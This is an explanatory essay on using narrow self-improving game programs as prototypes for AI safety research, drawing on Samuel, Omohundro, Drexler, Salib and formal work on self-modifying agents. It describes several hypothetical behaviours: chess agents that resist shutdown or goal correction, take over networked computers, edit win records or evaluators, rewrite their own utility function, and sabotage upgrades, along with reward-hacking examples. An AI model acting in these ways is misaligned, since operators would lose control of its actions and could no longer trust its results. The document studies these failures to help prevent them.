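# Narrow AI prototypes as thought experiments for safe self-improving systems

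## What a narrow prototype of a self-improving system is

In research on the safety of artificial intelligence, a narrow prototype is a small, single-purpose system that stands in for a much more capable one. Researchers build or imagine such systems to learn whether a program that improves itself still pursues its original goal, keeps to its task, and actually gets better. A program that could redesign itself without limit might end up with abilities or aims that nobody had checked, and a program that only plays a board game is an easy place to look for early signs of this.

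Programs of this kind go back to the 1950s. Arthur Samuel reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) that a computer could learn, in eight or ten hours of machine play, to play better checkers than the person who had programmed it. Samuel, an engineer at IBM, hoped that learning programs would spare people the labour of spelling out every method in detail.

The safety question came up decades later on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and the risks of AI. The thread *Isolated AI with no chat whatsoever* opened with the question of whether a superintelligent program could still do harm from a computer with no screen and no network connection. One commenter argued that most programs handle data about their own domain and never compute how to get out of the machine they run on, because nobody programmed them to, whereas a program that models the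 entire world and maximises some quantity in it might well try. The commenter then asked about a program restricted to modelling only part of the world, and called this approach restricting the AI's ontology, meaning the set of things the program can represent. As an example, the commenter asked whether anyone could write "a safe, recursively self-improving chess-playing AI".

The commenter, who said they did not need a better chess program, was interested partly because a safe self-improver in a narrow domain could serve as a prototype. The idea was also a thought experiment. The commenter hoped to learn why the Singularity Institute, a research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, preferred to pursue "friendly AI", a general AI with provably good goals. A companion proposal in the same comment let the program model the whole world but limited the changes it could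 make to itself. The program could not rewrite itself to send email, change the rule against doing so, or change the rule against changing that rule. The commenter guessed that proving a program cannot open a network connection might be easier than proving it friendly.

### Narrowness, improvement and goals

People build or train a narrow AI system for one kind of task. "Narrow" describes the system's range of tasks, so a chess program that can beat every living player is still narrow. A narrow system can also have a goal. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe the leading chess programs as goal-directed narrow AI, and use them to argue that a machine need not be conscious to act intelligently on its preferences.

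Samuel similarly distinguished two engineering approaches to machine learning. The first was to induce learning in a randomly connected network by reward and punishment, which he expected to lead to general-purpose learning machines. The second was to design a highly organised network to learn only specific things, and reprogram it for each new application. He chose the second because the computers of 1959 could manage it. The LessWrong commenter suspected that narrow and general are the ends of a continuum, and that a system might surpass people in many respects without becoming much of a threat.

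Self-improvement means that a system raises its own performance. It may adjust its parameters, rewrite its code or instructions, or design a later version of itself, called a successor. Self-modification covers any change a system makes to itself, including changes for the worse. In the chess question, "recursively" means that the improved version carries out the next round of improvement, ideally better than the last version did.

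Value stability is a separate property, which means that the system still pursues the same goal after it has modified itself. A system can keep improving without keeping its goal, as Samuel's checkers program illustrates. The program treated an advantage in pieces as good. Samuel noted that if the sign of that one term were reversed, the program would play "give-away" checkers, where the aim is to get rid of one's pieces, and its learning would only make it better at giving them away. He therefore held that the experimenter must fix the sign, as one of the instructions that define the task.

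### Three grades of self-improvement

A checkers program of Samuel's type looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. The score is, in its simplest form, a weighted sum:

V(s) = w₁f₁(s) + w₂f₂(s) + … + wₙfₙ(s)

Here s is a position, each f measures a feature of it, such as the difference in pieces or in available moves, and each w sets how much that feature counts. Suppose a piece counts for 8 and an available move for 2. If the program is one piece ahead but has three fewer moves than its opponent, the position scores 8 − 6 = 2, which is slightly good. If the program learns to count a move for 4, the same position scores 8 − 12 = −4, and the program will steer away from it.

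Changing the weights like this is parameter tuning, the mildest form of self-improvement. The program adjusts some numbers using a learning rule that never changes. Samuel's program went slightly further by also swapping features in and out of the sum, but it took them from a list he had written. He wanted it to invent its own features, but reported that nobody had found a satisfactory way to do this.

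At the next grade of self-improvement, the program rewrites its own procedure. It might replace its search method, add a feature that no programmer thought of, or change the learning rule that adjusts its weights. Changing the learning rule matters most for recursive self-improvement because it affects how well the program improves from then on. A program that only tunes its parameters keeps the same learning rule even after it becomes good at checkers.

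Building a successor goes further still. The checkers program writes another checkers program, perhaps with an entirely different design, and hands the game over to it. The successor need not inherit any code, and its predecessor gave it any goal it has.

The grades differ in how much of the system the designer can keep fixed. In parameter tuning, the designer can put the piece-advantage term outside the reach of the learning rule, which keeps the program's values stable with almost no extra work. Once a program can rewrite its own procedure, that protection lasts only as long as the code that enforces it, which is why the LessWrong commenter wanted to also ban changes to the ban itself. A program that builds successors must either copy the goal faithfully or state it well enough for a different design to pursue.

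A narrow prototype that improves itself at the higher grades is likely to be less narrow than its task. Chess is a closed domain, since fixed rules fully specify its states, actions and score. The set of all programs that play chess is not closed in this way, and writing a better one requires some understanding of algorithms, memory and running time. A chess program can tune its weights while representing nothing except chess, but it is not clear that it could redesign itself without representing these other things too.

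### The evaluator

Every self-improving system needs an evaluator, a part that scores proposed changes and so decides which to keep. A program without one can still modify itself, but its changes are arbitrary, and most arbitrary changes to a working program make it worse.

One possible evaluator for checkers is to have the changed version play the old one and keep the winner. Samuel had a neutral part of his program judge such games, and he later required a majority of wins before a new scoring formula replaced the old one, since a single win could be luck. But a game averaged 68 moves and yielded only one result, and he wanted the program to learn after each move. This led to what he called a logical difficulty, because the only measure available from move to move was the scoring formula that the process was supposed to improve.

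He got around this by using the formula twice. The program scored a position directly, then later compared that score with one it obtained by looking further ahead. Looking ahead makes a crude formula more reliable, because a threat that is hard to see now will have led to a lost piece a few moves later. If the two scores differed, the program treated the direct score as the wrong one and adjusted the weights to bring it closer to the other. By this reasoning, if the direct scores always matched the look-ahead scores, the formula would be as good as looking ahead to the end of the game.

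Samuel pointed out in a footnote that a program could reach perfect agreement by keeping only features that never change, such as the number of squares on the board. That number is the same now and ten moves later, so the two scores would match exactly, but the program would have learned nothing about checkers. Samuel prevented this by forcing the piece-advantage term into the formula. Captures change that term, so the program could not eliminate the mismatch by using only constant features.

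Researchers now call this specification gaming, meaning that a system scores well on the stated measure in a way its designers did not want. Samuel identified the loophole by reasoning and did not report that his program had found it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) calls the general problem "reward hacking" and illustrates it with a fictional office-cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for an environment free of messes, it might disable its vision so that it finds none.

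"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, or have the right one but be unable to evaluate it often enough. Even with the right objective, the system may behave badly because it learned from too little data or poor data. Samuel's case shows how the second problem can lead to the first. Winning was the correct measure, but it was available only once a game, so he substituted one he could evaluate more often, and the substitute was flawed. Designers of systems for vaguer tasks should expect to need a substitute too, since even a measure as exact as winning at checkers needed one.

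Whether a system can change its evaluator matters as much as what the evaluator measures. Samuel kept the evaluator of his self-play games separate from the weights being adjusted. A system that can rewrite its whole procedure may also be able to rewrite its evaluator, and then the quickest way to raise its score is to change how the evaluator assigns scores.

### Why researchers choose games

Samuel wrote that a game is more convenient than a problem from life because it removes many complications of detail. He also preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules left more room to concentrate on learning. He then listed five characteristics that make an activity suitable for such a study, and they still explain well why later researchers kept returning to games.

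1. The activity must not be deterministic in the practical sense. In 1959 nobody knew an algorithm that guaranteed a win or a draw at checkers, and exploring every line of play would have taken an absurd number of centuries. A program therefore had something to learn.
2. It must have a definite goal, and at least one intermediate goal that bears on it and whose sign is known. In checkers the goal is to leave the opponent unable to move, and the main intermediate goal is an advantage in pieces.
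3. Its rules must be definite and known. Samuel remarked that many problems of economic importance fail this test.
4. There must be a background of knowledge against which to test progress.
5. The activity should be familiar to many people, so that they can understand what the program does. Human opponents also add "spice", and help to convince anyone who doubts that machines can learn.

The fourth condition gives the experimenter a measure of performance that the program does not control. Samuel took recorded games by checkers masters and had the program rate the legal moves at each point. He then computed C = (L − H)/(L + H), where L is the number of moves the program rated below the master's choice and H is the number it rated above. A value of 1 means the program always ranked the master's move first, and 0 means it placed as many moves above as below. Hand-set formulas he tried scored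 from 0.2 to about 0.6. The measure works only until a program plays better than the masters, because disagreement with them is then no longer a sign of error.

Samuel also relied on being able to repeat trials easily, which the list omits. His program could play both sides of the board, so it needed no opponent and could run whenever the machine was free. This was an early form of self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself or its earlier versions.

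These conveniences also limit what the prototype can show about side effects. Amodei and colleagues describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. The robot's objective covers one aspect of a large environment and gives no value to the rest. In checkers, the whole state is on the board and the rules settle what counts, so a program has nothing outside its task to damage. The absence of such damage is therefore not evidence that the program avoids side effects. To study them, a researcher has to add something to the game that the score ignores.

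### What a prototype can establish

Some prototypes are working programs. Others are toy models, simplified to keep only the features that seem to matter for one question, and some, like the cleaning robot, exist only on paper. Prototypes serve three purposes. A result transfers if it also holds in a system or setting other than the one that produced it, and the case for transfer differs with each purpose.

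A single good example from a prototype can show that something is possible, as Samuel's did when he found that a program can outplay its programmer. Extending such a result to general systems requires an argument that the conditions behind the example will be present there too. Failure to find an effect in a prototype is much weaker evidence, since a small program may behave well only because it is unable to misbehave. Amodei and colleagues observe that an agent may need to be quite sophisticated before it can hack its reward in a dangerous way, and suggest that this may be why the problem had received so little study.

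Other prototypes expose a mechanism. In an early version of Samuel's checkers program, learning began to oscillate, and he traced the problem to comparing scores from before and after a change in the formula. He likened it to the instability that long delays in a feedback loop cause in an electrical circuit. His explanation does not depend on checkers, so it should apply to any system that changes its own measure and then compares new measurements with old ones. Arguing that the finding transfers to a larger system means showing that the larger system does this.

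Measuring how often something happens is the most demanding use of a prototype. An imagined prototype cannot provide a rate at all, and a real one must be run many times. Samuel warned that his series of games were too short to show that the learning procedure was completely stable. Even a precise rate describes only the systems, tasks and evaluator used to measure it. Applying it to a general system requires an argument that the runs are a fair sample of what that system will encounter.

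The LessWrong question is only whether a safe self-improving chess program is possible. This is harder to answer than it looks, because "safe" covers every version the program might turn itself into, including versions nobody has run yet. A long record of good behaviour would therefore be encouraging but not conclusive.

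## Imagined cases: the chess program that improves itself

The LessWrong commenter hoped that chess might be a safe domain for a self-improving program. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) argues that even chess is dangerous by default. He imagines a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers take special precautions, he argues, the robot will resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. He thinks these behaviours follow from the pursuit of a goal, even if nobody programs them in.

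An imaginary robot can only expose a mechanism, and this one matters only if its premises hold for a program that somebody might build.

### Omohundro's premises

Omohundro went through the argument step by step in a conference talk in March 2008 and published the transcript in 2009 as *AGI-08 Talk*. The argument needs five premises, some of which he leaves implicit.

1. The robot has a goal, and takes whichever actions in the world are most likely to accomplish it.
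2. It can predict the effects of its actions, including effects on itself and on its later versions.
3. Its possible actions reach beyond the chessboard. It can copy files, obtain hardware, change its own software or interfere with somebody who is about to unplug it.
4. Some conditions help with almost any goal, such as staying switched on, keeping the same goal, and having more energy and computing power.
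5. Nothing in the robot's goal counts against the harm it does along the way.

A chess robot that is off plays no chess, so an action that leads to shutdown scores very badly by the robot's own measure. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) reduces the argument to this step, which Omohundro says his nine-year-old nephew could follow and explain to friends. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the robot a more definite goal, winning as many games as possible, and defines a "drive" as a tendency that a system acts on unless something explicitly contradicts it. The claim is therefore about default behavior, which a designer can change by adding the right contradiction.

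A faster search algorithm would help the chess robot in every game it ever plays, so the robot has a strong reason to improve itself by looking for one. But a modification that subtly changed its goal would do damage for just as long. Omohundro concludes that the robot would study itself closely before changing anything, and would write its goal down clearly so that later versions could not misinterpret it.

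The clear form he has in mind is a utility function, which assigns a number U(o) to each possible outcome o. A rational agent then picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability the agent gives to outcome o if it takes action a. Omohundro relies on a theorem from economics that an agent whose behaviour does not fit this pattern can lose resources for nothing. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying to travel in a circle without ever being better off by its own standards. Rivals and natural selection remove only the flaws that somebody is already exploiting, whereas a self-improving system could search its own design for every flaw of this kind.

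An agent of this kind would also protect its utility function, because a version with a different function would work towards something else. Omohundro allows three exceptions. The function might refer to its own stored value, it might take up so much storage that the agent would benefit from deleting unused parts, or the agent might gain by visibly committing itself to retaliate against anyone who harms it. He treats all three as odd cases. Later researchers tried to prove under what conditions an agent would keep its goal.

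In the 2008 paper he applies the argument to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms, provided the system is "sufficiently powerful". Much depends on what this phrase means, because a chess program can become very powerful at chess without satisfying the second or third premise.

### The reply that somebody has to specify the drives

*No Basic AI Drives*, a LessWrong post, grants that intelligence would help with almost any goal, but denies that a system would therefore use all the intelligence it has or seek more. It compares general intelligence to a human infant's potential. Without its evolved drives to avoid pain, find food and gain status, the infant would not grow up to try to rule a country, even though it would be just as capable of doing so.

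The author argues that a machine needs more than a goal. A machine told to reach Africa, but not how or how soon, might as well wait for continental drift. People care about speed and survival because of evolution, but a designer has to specify both for a machine. Safety researchers say that an AI will not be friendly unless somebody defines friendliness precisely. The author applies the same reasoning to unbounded self-improvement, which is also a complex behaviour, and sees no reason to expect it as a side effect.

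In the comments, the author said that no level of general intelligence would by itself make a chess program start improving its chess skills without limit, and that somebody would have to cause it to do so. Even avoiding death would require a definition of death, such as whether a program dies when it stops computing or when it moves to different hardware.

One commenter objected that chess programs already find means that nobody specified. The programmer defines checkmate, and the program finds a way to reach it. If two lines both mate in three moves, it might take the first one it found. Another participant pointed out that an instruction to maximise f(x) becomes a program only when somebody adds a method, such as trying 1,000 random values of x and remembering the best. Both comments are right, and they show that the original question was not precise enough. A programmer need not list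 every means, but must define the space in which the program searches for them. For an ordinary chess program, that space contains only sequences of legal moves.

The continental-drift example held up less well to criticism. A commenter supposed that an AI values being in Africa at 100 units, and that each year it has a 0.00001 per cent chance of breaking down or being destroyed. By waiting a year, it loses an expected 100 × 0.0000001 = 0.00001 units. The loss is tiny, but a pure maximiser that gains nothing by waiting will leave at once. The post's author conceded the point for "a full-blown expected utility maximizer" that could make such calculations about the real world, but replied that this was a sophisticated design that nobody would arrive at by luck. The commenter remarked that traffic lights have not started trying to refine their goals, and agreed to restrict the argument to general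 AIs.

After these concessions, the two sides mostly disagreed about what people will build, and here the critics of the post had good arguments. If one early general AI out of a thousand improves itself without limit, it is little comfort that the other 999 do not. Programmers also write programs for a purpose rather than picking them at random. They usually want results quickly, and may well include a function that searches for better options. These points weaken the post as reassurance about general AI, but they barely affect its claims about chess programs, where such a function, in the usual design, searches for better moves.

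### Restricting what the program can represent

The proposal to restrict an AI's ontology would turn this feature of chess programs into a safety measure. It attacks Omohundro's second and third premises. A program that cannot represent the computer it runs on cannot assign a low value to somebody switching that computer off. The proposal drew several replies in the LessWrong thread.

One participant asked whether the program would think about chess in the abstract or play against real people. A program that learns which moves its opponents tend to make, beyond what the rules imply, has some concept of an opponent. It could form and test hypotheses about this opponent. Each move would then give it information about the outside world, and after enough games the program might build a model of that world to predict moves better. It might even send messages coded in its moves, offering to help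 someone gain power in exchange for easy wins.

As a rough estimate, if an opponent chooses among 32 legal moves, each choice sends at most 5 bits through this channel. At 40 moves a game, 1,000 games would carry at most 200,000 bits, or 25,000 bytes, about as much as a 4,000-word article in plain text. The real figure would be lower because many moves are predictable, but a program that can frame the right hypotheses could still learn a fair amount about people from it.

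The participant had in mind AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its observations. AIXI is therefore a poor stand-in for a restricted program, which excludes most explanations by design. For example, a table of how often opponents play each move cannot represent an opponent as a person who might accept a bribe, however much data goes into it. A chess program also doesn't need a model of its opponent. It can assume that the opponent will always make the best reply, and if it trains only by self-play, it receives no moves from outside. The channel becomes a problem when designers want the program to exploit the weaknesses of particular people and give it a rich enough language to describe them.

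Another participant was more sympathetic and suggested that a better prototype than chess would be a specialised program that turns English descriptions into working software by searching through possible designs. It could design an improved version of itself as easily as anything else. Yet the participant saw little risk of unexpected behaviour, because the program would have no part that would motivate it to do anything except run design searches on request.

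The same participant then raised the difficulty that good software design may require knowledge of human psychology, the business an application serves, and the world in which people will use it. Some would say it takes full human-like intelligence. Each function that designers add to supply this knowledge makes the program more complex and unexpected interactions more likely. The participant considered even a working version a stopgap, because a program with a lot of computing power can do more damage when it goes wrong and might create a dangerous general AI as a by-product of some other job. Restricted representation therefore looks more secure for tasks like chess, where the rules supply everything the program needs to know, than for the tasks people most want done.

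This participant called the companion proposal, to limit how the program could change itself, a lost cause. People cannot write rules tight enough to withstand a determined search for loopholes, as contract law and computer security both show. Omohundro argued much the same in his talk. An intelligent system will treat any barrier to a modification that serves its goals as a problem to solve. If its designers give it a revulsion against changing its own code, it might build another agent to do the forbidden computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and modify that instead.

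Both objections depend on the system being able to represent the barrier and having something to gain by getting around it. That describes the program in the companion proposal well, since it still has a model of the whole world, but not a program that represents nothing beyond the board.

### Improvement spread over many services

The design program in the thread resembles a proposal that K. Eric Drexler (2019) worked out at book length in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler recalled hearing the chess argument around 1990 from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who told him that a machine attempting perfect chess might have the subgoal of converting the universe's resources into computers.

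Drexler starts from how people produce AI systems, through research and development. AI can automate more and more of the tasks in this work. AI technology would then improve recursively, with each round of better tools speeding up the next, but the improvement would be spread over many systems, and no single agent would need to rewrite itself. He calls the result comprehensive AI services, which include the development of new services.

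For chess, the arrangement might have one service that proposes changes to an engine, another that plays test games, and a third that checks how much memory each new version uses, while people decide what to release. The chess engine gets steadily better but never designs anything. The service that designs engines has a bounded job and gains nothing from winning tournaments. Drexler argues more generally that optimising a system for a bounded task is itself a bounded task, and that adding new capabilities does not require self-modification.

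He also finds a gap in the argument from rationality to drives. Trivial agents can satisfy the conditions of the expected utility theorem, and a highly intelligent system need not optimise a broad utility function. A program whose utility function covers only the position on the board can be consistent, with no circular preferences for a rival to exploit. The theorem does not restrict what the utility function covers, so removing all of the program's inconsistencies would not make it value electricity.

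Drexler addresses the need for wider knowledge by separating what a system knows from what it tries to do. Machine translation systems, for example, learn from open-ended collections of text, and knowing more about the world can make them better translators, but their task remains translation. If he is right, a useful design program could know about psychology and business without becoming an agent that acts in either field. Its safety would then come from its bounded task, and restricting what it can represent would be only one of several ways to keep the task bounded.

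Drexler does not claim that this removes the danger. Somebody could use such services to build a dangerous agent, and he writes that further study is needed of the conditions under which a collection of services avoids agent-like behaviour. In a November 2025 newsletter, *Why AI Systems Don’t Want Anything*, he writes that people expect AI systems to have drives because every intelligence they had met before came from biological evolution. Selection also shapes AI systems, but the pressures are different. A chess engine will become whatever its test games select for, which is a reason to examine closely what those tests reward.

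### Salib's reason not to improve

In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions a different step. He accepts that capable systems would protect themselves and their goals, but argues that this gives them a reason to avoid self-improvement, since a more capable successor might threaten its predecessor the way a very capable AI might threaten people. He uses words like "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that a system act as if it had such states.

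Salib argues that the obvious solution, in which an AI copies its goal into its successor, may fail in two ways. First, the goal may refer to the AI that holds it. If a program's goal is to win games itself, an exact copy's goal is for the copy to win, so the two compete for the same tournaments.

The second concerns goals that a system picks up in training. Suppose developers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to value bending metal into clips. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. This is an improvement by the measure of the original reward, but a disaster for the first AI, which values bending. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests where keys were scarce. When they later gave it more keys than it could use, it kept collecting them.

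Improving in small steps may not avoid the problem. In a shorter forum version of the paper, Salib considers a system whose values drift as it improves. The changed system would protect its new values rather than revert to the old ones. The earlier system might not foresee the drift unless it could already interpret its own parameters.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a successor, and giving a successor its current goals. If it can pass on its goals before it can improve itself, it has no reason to hold back. Salib expects it to recognise the risk first, because this takes only part of the understanding that deliberate self-improvement requires. He expects it to learn to pass on its goals last, because there are many more ways to build a capable system than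 to build a capable one with particular goals. He therefore predicted that progress would level off for a time at roughly human ability, at least if the decision were up to AIs. Progress since 2024 is a poor test of this prediction because human developers have chosen to drive it.

Salib and Omohundro both think that a capable system would treat a change of goal as a serious loss. Omohundro expects it to take great care and then improve itself, while Salib expects it to wait until it can do so safely. They disagree because they imagine the goal differently. Omohundro's robot can write its goal down, but a system that learned its goal from rewards may have it scattered across billions of parameters, with no way to find and copy it. A chess program with a hand-written definition of winning is much closer to Omohundro's robot, so Salib's argument applies to it less strongly.

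Salib's argument does not cover most chess programs, because he excludes narrow tools that have no model of their own goals. Such a tool cannot recognise that a successor's goals might differ. He considers it a serious danger that people might use these tools to improve AI. A reluctance to improve also does not make a system safe. Salib suggests that AIs might prevent people from building better models by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code, and a chess program that sabotaged its own upgrades in this way would be stable but unsafe.

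### Two chess programs

A worked example shows how much depends on the way a program's goal and options are set up. All of its numbers are invented.

Program A maximises its chance of winning within the rules. In a position s, it chooses the legal move m with the highest P(win | s, m). Program B maximises the number of wins recorded in the world over its next 1,000 games. It chooses from every action its computer can carry out, including ones unrelated to chess.

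Each program wins 60 per cent of its games. Now suppose that taking over other computers on the network would let a program look much further ahead and win 99 per cent. For B, the gain is

1,000 × 0.99 − 1,000 × 0.60 = 990 − 600 = 390 wins.

If the takeover used up playing time, B would miss as many as 393 games to carry it out, since winning 99 per cent of the remaining 607 would still give it slightly more than 600 wins. If failure meant that the operators shut B down before its first game, B would still try as long as the chance of failure was below about 39 per cent. B also has a reason to interfere with an ordinary shutdown, since an operator who plans to switch it off after 400 games would take away an expected 360 wins.

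The takeover has no value for A, positive or negative, because A ranks only legal moves, and taking over a computer is not one. More intelligence of the same kind would improve A's estimates of P(win | s, m) but would not add anything to M(s). Even if A became the best chess player in the world, taking over the network would still not be among its options.

If B's goal refers to the record and not to the games, B can also edit the record. That gives it 1,000 recorded wins at once, 10 more than the takeover would, without playing any chess. Omohundro describes this failure in his talk. A robot whose utility function refers to an internal register that counts its wins can simply increase the number in the register. He recommends defining the goal by what the designer wants to happen in the world. This stops the robot from faking its score, but because its goal is still about the world, computers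 and power switches still affect whether it achieves that goal. A avoids both problems because its goal concerns an abstract game. General language models that have tampered with a chess game they were told to win look more like B.

### What happens when A rewrites its engine

A is safe in this example partly because it does not improve itself. Suppose its designers now let it generate changes to its own code. An evaluator plays each changed version against the old one on an ordinary computer and keeps the change that wins most often. The table gives invented results for three changes.

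| Change to the engine | Win rate on the real computer | Win rate with equal resources |
|---|---|---|
| Examines promising moves first | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Claims so much memory that the computer closes other programs | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Keeps the processor busy during the opponent's turn | 0.71 | 0.50 |

Only the first change makes A better at chess. The evaluator keeps the third change, which slows the opponent down. Playing more test games would not correct this, because the new version wins more often on that computer.

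A commenter in another forum discussion described a plausible way for the memory example to happen. A chess program that looks at many lines of play can run out of memory, and some operating systems respond by closing programs, which may not include the one that caused the shortage. If a different program is closed, the chess program has more memory, searches further and wins more games. If a learning process rewards the wins, it will reinforce whatever style of search led to them. The chess program needs no information about other programs for this to happen.

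Rewriting A therefore reopens part of the closed domain. A still considers only legal moves when it plays, but the evaluator that chooses among versions of A responds to anything that affects the measured result, including the processor, the memory, the clock and the opponent's program. Restricting what A can represent does not prevent this, because the evaluator selects versions by their effects. Salib mentions a similar real case, in which developers penalised game-playing programs for getting killed, and the programs found complicated sequences of actions that crashed the game when they were about to lose.

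Designers can close much of the gap again. They can allow each version a fixed number of positions to examine instead of a fixed time, cap its memory, run the opponent on separate hardware, and reject any code that opens a network connection. Limits on self-modification have a better chance here than in the companion proposal from the LessWrong thread, because A is not searching for a way around them. Even so, designers can only block the leaks they have thought of, and a blind search that tests millions of changes may find others. Because the limits create artificial conditions, the improved engine may also turn out slower on the computers where people actually use it.

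### Where the disagreement lies

Omohundro and his critics disagree about whether a self-improving chess program would resemble A or B. Both sides could accept everything he says about B, and also that A as first described will never interfere with a power switch. Which one the program would resemble depends first on whether its goal refers to a game in the abstract or to events in the world, and then on what it can represent. The rewriting example adds a third factor, the range of changes the program can search over. That range can bring in effects from outside the board even when the goal and the representation leave them out.

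The remaining premise concerns whether the program's effort has a limit, and a modest goal gives less protection than it seems to. Suppose B's goal is to win only 500 games out of 1,000. At a win rate of 60 per cent, its chance of falling short is less than one in a billion, so taking over the network would barely improve its chance of success. But a program that maximises that chance will still take over the network for the tiny gain, unless doing so has some drawback.

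In *Could A Chess Computer Take Over The World?*, an article for Chess.com, Pete recounts that the writer James Barrat once asked Omohundro how a chess computer could come to pursue anything beyond the chessboard. Omohundro imagined a machine that has just played its best possible game and is about to turn itself off. It cannot turn itself back on, so it first considers whether the game really took place or somebody tricked it. Unless instructed otherwise, it might spend enormous resources making sure. Its goal is limited to a single game, and the trouble comes entirely from the unlimited checking.

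Ordinary chess programs avoid this because they stop when their time for a move runs out, even if the best move is still uncertain. In a self-improving program, the time limit is part of the code. If the program can edit the limit and the evaluator rewards wins, a version that takes longer over its moves will tend to beat one that obeys the limit, so the evaluator will select the slower version.

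## Proofs about idealised agents that rewrite themselves

Omohundro's argument that an agent would protect its goal was informal. Other researchers have tried to make it exact by defining an idealised agent, which always takes the action with the highest expected score, and proving what it does when it can change itself. Some proofs concern an agent that knows what each change would do and must decide whether to adopt a new goal. Others concern an agent that must decide whether to trust a successor whose choices it cannot foresee.

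### Which goal judges the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) extended the usual model of an agent, in which the agent takes an action at each step and the environment returns a percept (whatever the agent observes). In their version, each action also specifies the policy (the rule for choosing actions) or the utility function that the agent will use from the next step on. An agent that wants to stay as it is specifies its current policy or utility function.

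This model deliberately exaggerates the agent's powers by letting it make any change at any time without using any resources. If an agent with these powers leaves its goal alone, a less powerful agent of the same design should too.

What such an agent does depends on how it calculates the value Q of an action. Everitt and colleagues compared three ways:

Hedonistic: Q(h, a) = E[u′(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

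Ignorant: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π)]

Realistic: Q(h, a) = E[u(h′) + γ · V(h′, π′)]

Here h is the history so far, a is the action, and h′ is the history one step later. The present goal and policy are u and π, and the action installs the new goal u′ and the new policy π′. V is the value of everything that comes later, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later score count for less. The ignorant and realistic agents apply the present goal u to the whole future. The hedonistic agent scores each later step by whatever goal it will have by then.

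Everitt and colleagues proved that a hedonistic agent can do no better than to install a goal that gives every possible history the maximum score. An ignorant agent predicts that its current policy will keep choosing its actions however it modifies itself. It therefore rates all modifications as equally good and may damage itself by accident. Researchers later built a small gridworld with whisky and gold to test whether learning agents make this kind of mistake.

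Their main theorem concerns the realistic agent, and has two assumptions. The agent's beliefs and its initial goal must depend only on what happens in the world, so that a modification earns no reward or penalty in itself. The initial policy π₁ must also be optimal by the realistic formula. Then at every step t of the history that actually occurs,

Q₁(h, π_t(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h)).

In words, the agent's policy at step t, after any number of modifications, chooses an action exactly as good by the original goal as the one the original policy would have chosen.

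The proof proceeds one step at a time. Suppose the current policy is still optimal by the original goal but installs a next policy that would act badly after some percept. The agent gives every percept a probability above zero, so this lowers the action's expected value. Keeping the original policy would have scored higher, which contradicts the assumption that the current policy is optimal.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result of this kind, for an agent that modifies itself only if the change brings a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues point out that this proves only that some optimal policy does not modify the agent, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their theorem covers every optimal policy, including those that break ties at random. A realistic agent may still modify itself, but only in ways that are harmless as judged by its original goal.

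The guarantee does not cover situations that the agent will never bring about. A chess program that never opens with the rook's pawn could delete all its knowledge of the positions that follow that opening. This is harmless by the theorem's standard, but it would matter to anyone who later reused the program's code for another purpose.

### A hundred games of chess

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a generally intelligent agent that plays chess through a text interface. The designers expect it to type moves, but a bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

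Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has 100 games to play and each win is worth one point, with no discount for later games. If it keeps its goal, it will win 60. If it installs the "always satisfied" goal, it will score 100 by that goal but win only 50 games, because the new goal ranks all moves equally.

| Agent | Its estimate if it keeps the goal | Its estimate if it rewrites the goal | What it does | Games it really wins |
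|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 60 | 100 | Rewrites | 50 |
| Ignorant | 60 | 60 | Either, by chance | 60 or 50 |
| Realistic | 60 | 50 | Keeps | 60 |

The ignorant agent's second estimate is wrong because the agent assumes that its present policy will play all 100 games, so it misses the ten wins it would lose. The hedonistic agent predicts its score correctly and gives up the ten wins anyway, because by then it will no longer count them.

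The realistic agent behaves as Omohundro predicted only because it both foresees how a modification would change its later choices and judges those choices by its current goal. Intelligence provides only the foresight, while the agent's design determines which goal it judges by. Everitt and colleagues warn that designers who reward a system for its score at each moment, as in reinforcement learning, may build a hedonistic agent.

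The same arithmetic makes the realistic agent hard to correct. Suppose the designers realise they should have asked for instructive games against beginners, and that an agent with this goal would win only 30 games. The agent compares 60 with 30 and resists the change, just as it rejected the "always satisfied" goal. It can judge a change of goal only by its present goal, under which helpful and harmful changes both score badly. Everitt and colleagues note a similar problem with learning. If designers want the agent's goal to change as it learns more about their wishes, it may modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove a habit of trying unfamiliar actions, because exploring usually lowers its expected score.

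The theorem also does not stop an agent from tampering with its inputs. The chess agent could leave its goal alone and alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins that never happened. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied this with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent set its own observations to anything. They compared agents that seek reward, a fixed goal, correct predictions or knowledge. The box undermined the aims of all but the knowledge-seeking agent, which gains nothing from observations it has made up.

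Ring and Orseau also put the agent's code inside the environment, where outside events could read and change it. Such an agent dies if something overwrites its program. They found that a reward-seeking agent in this setting behaves like one whose only task is to survive, because once it can give itself any reward, the only threat left is interruption. In a related 2011 paper on self-modification and mortality, they had already considered an agent that evaluates its modifications much as the realistic agent does.

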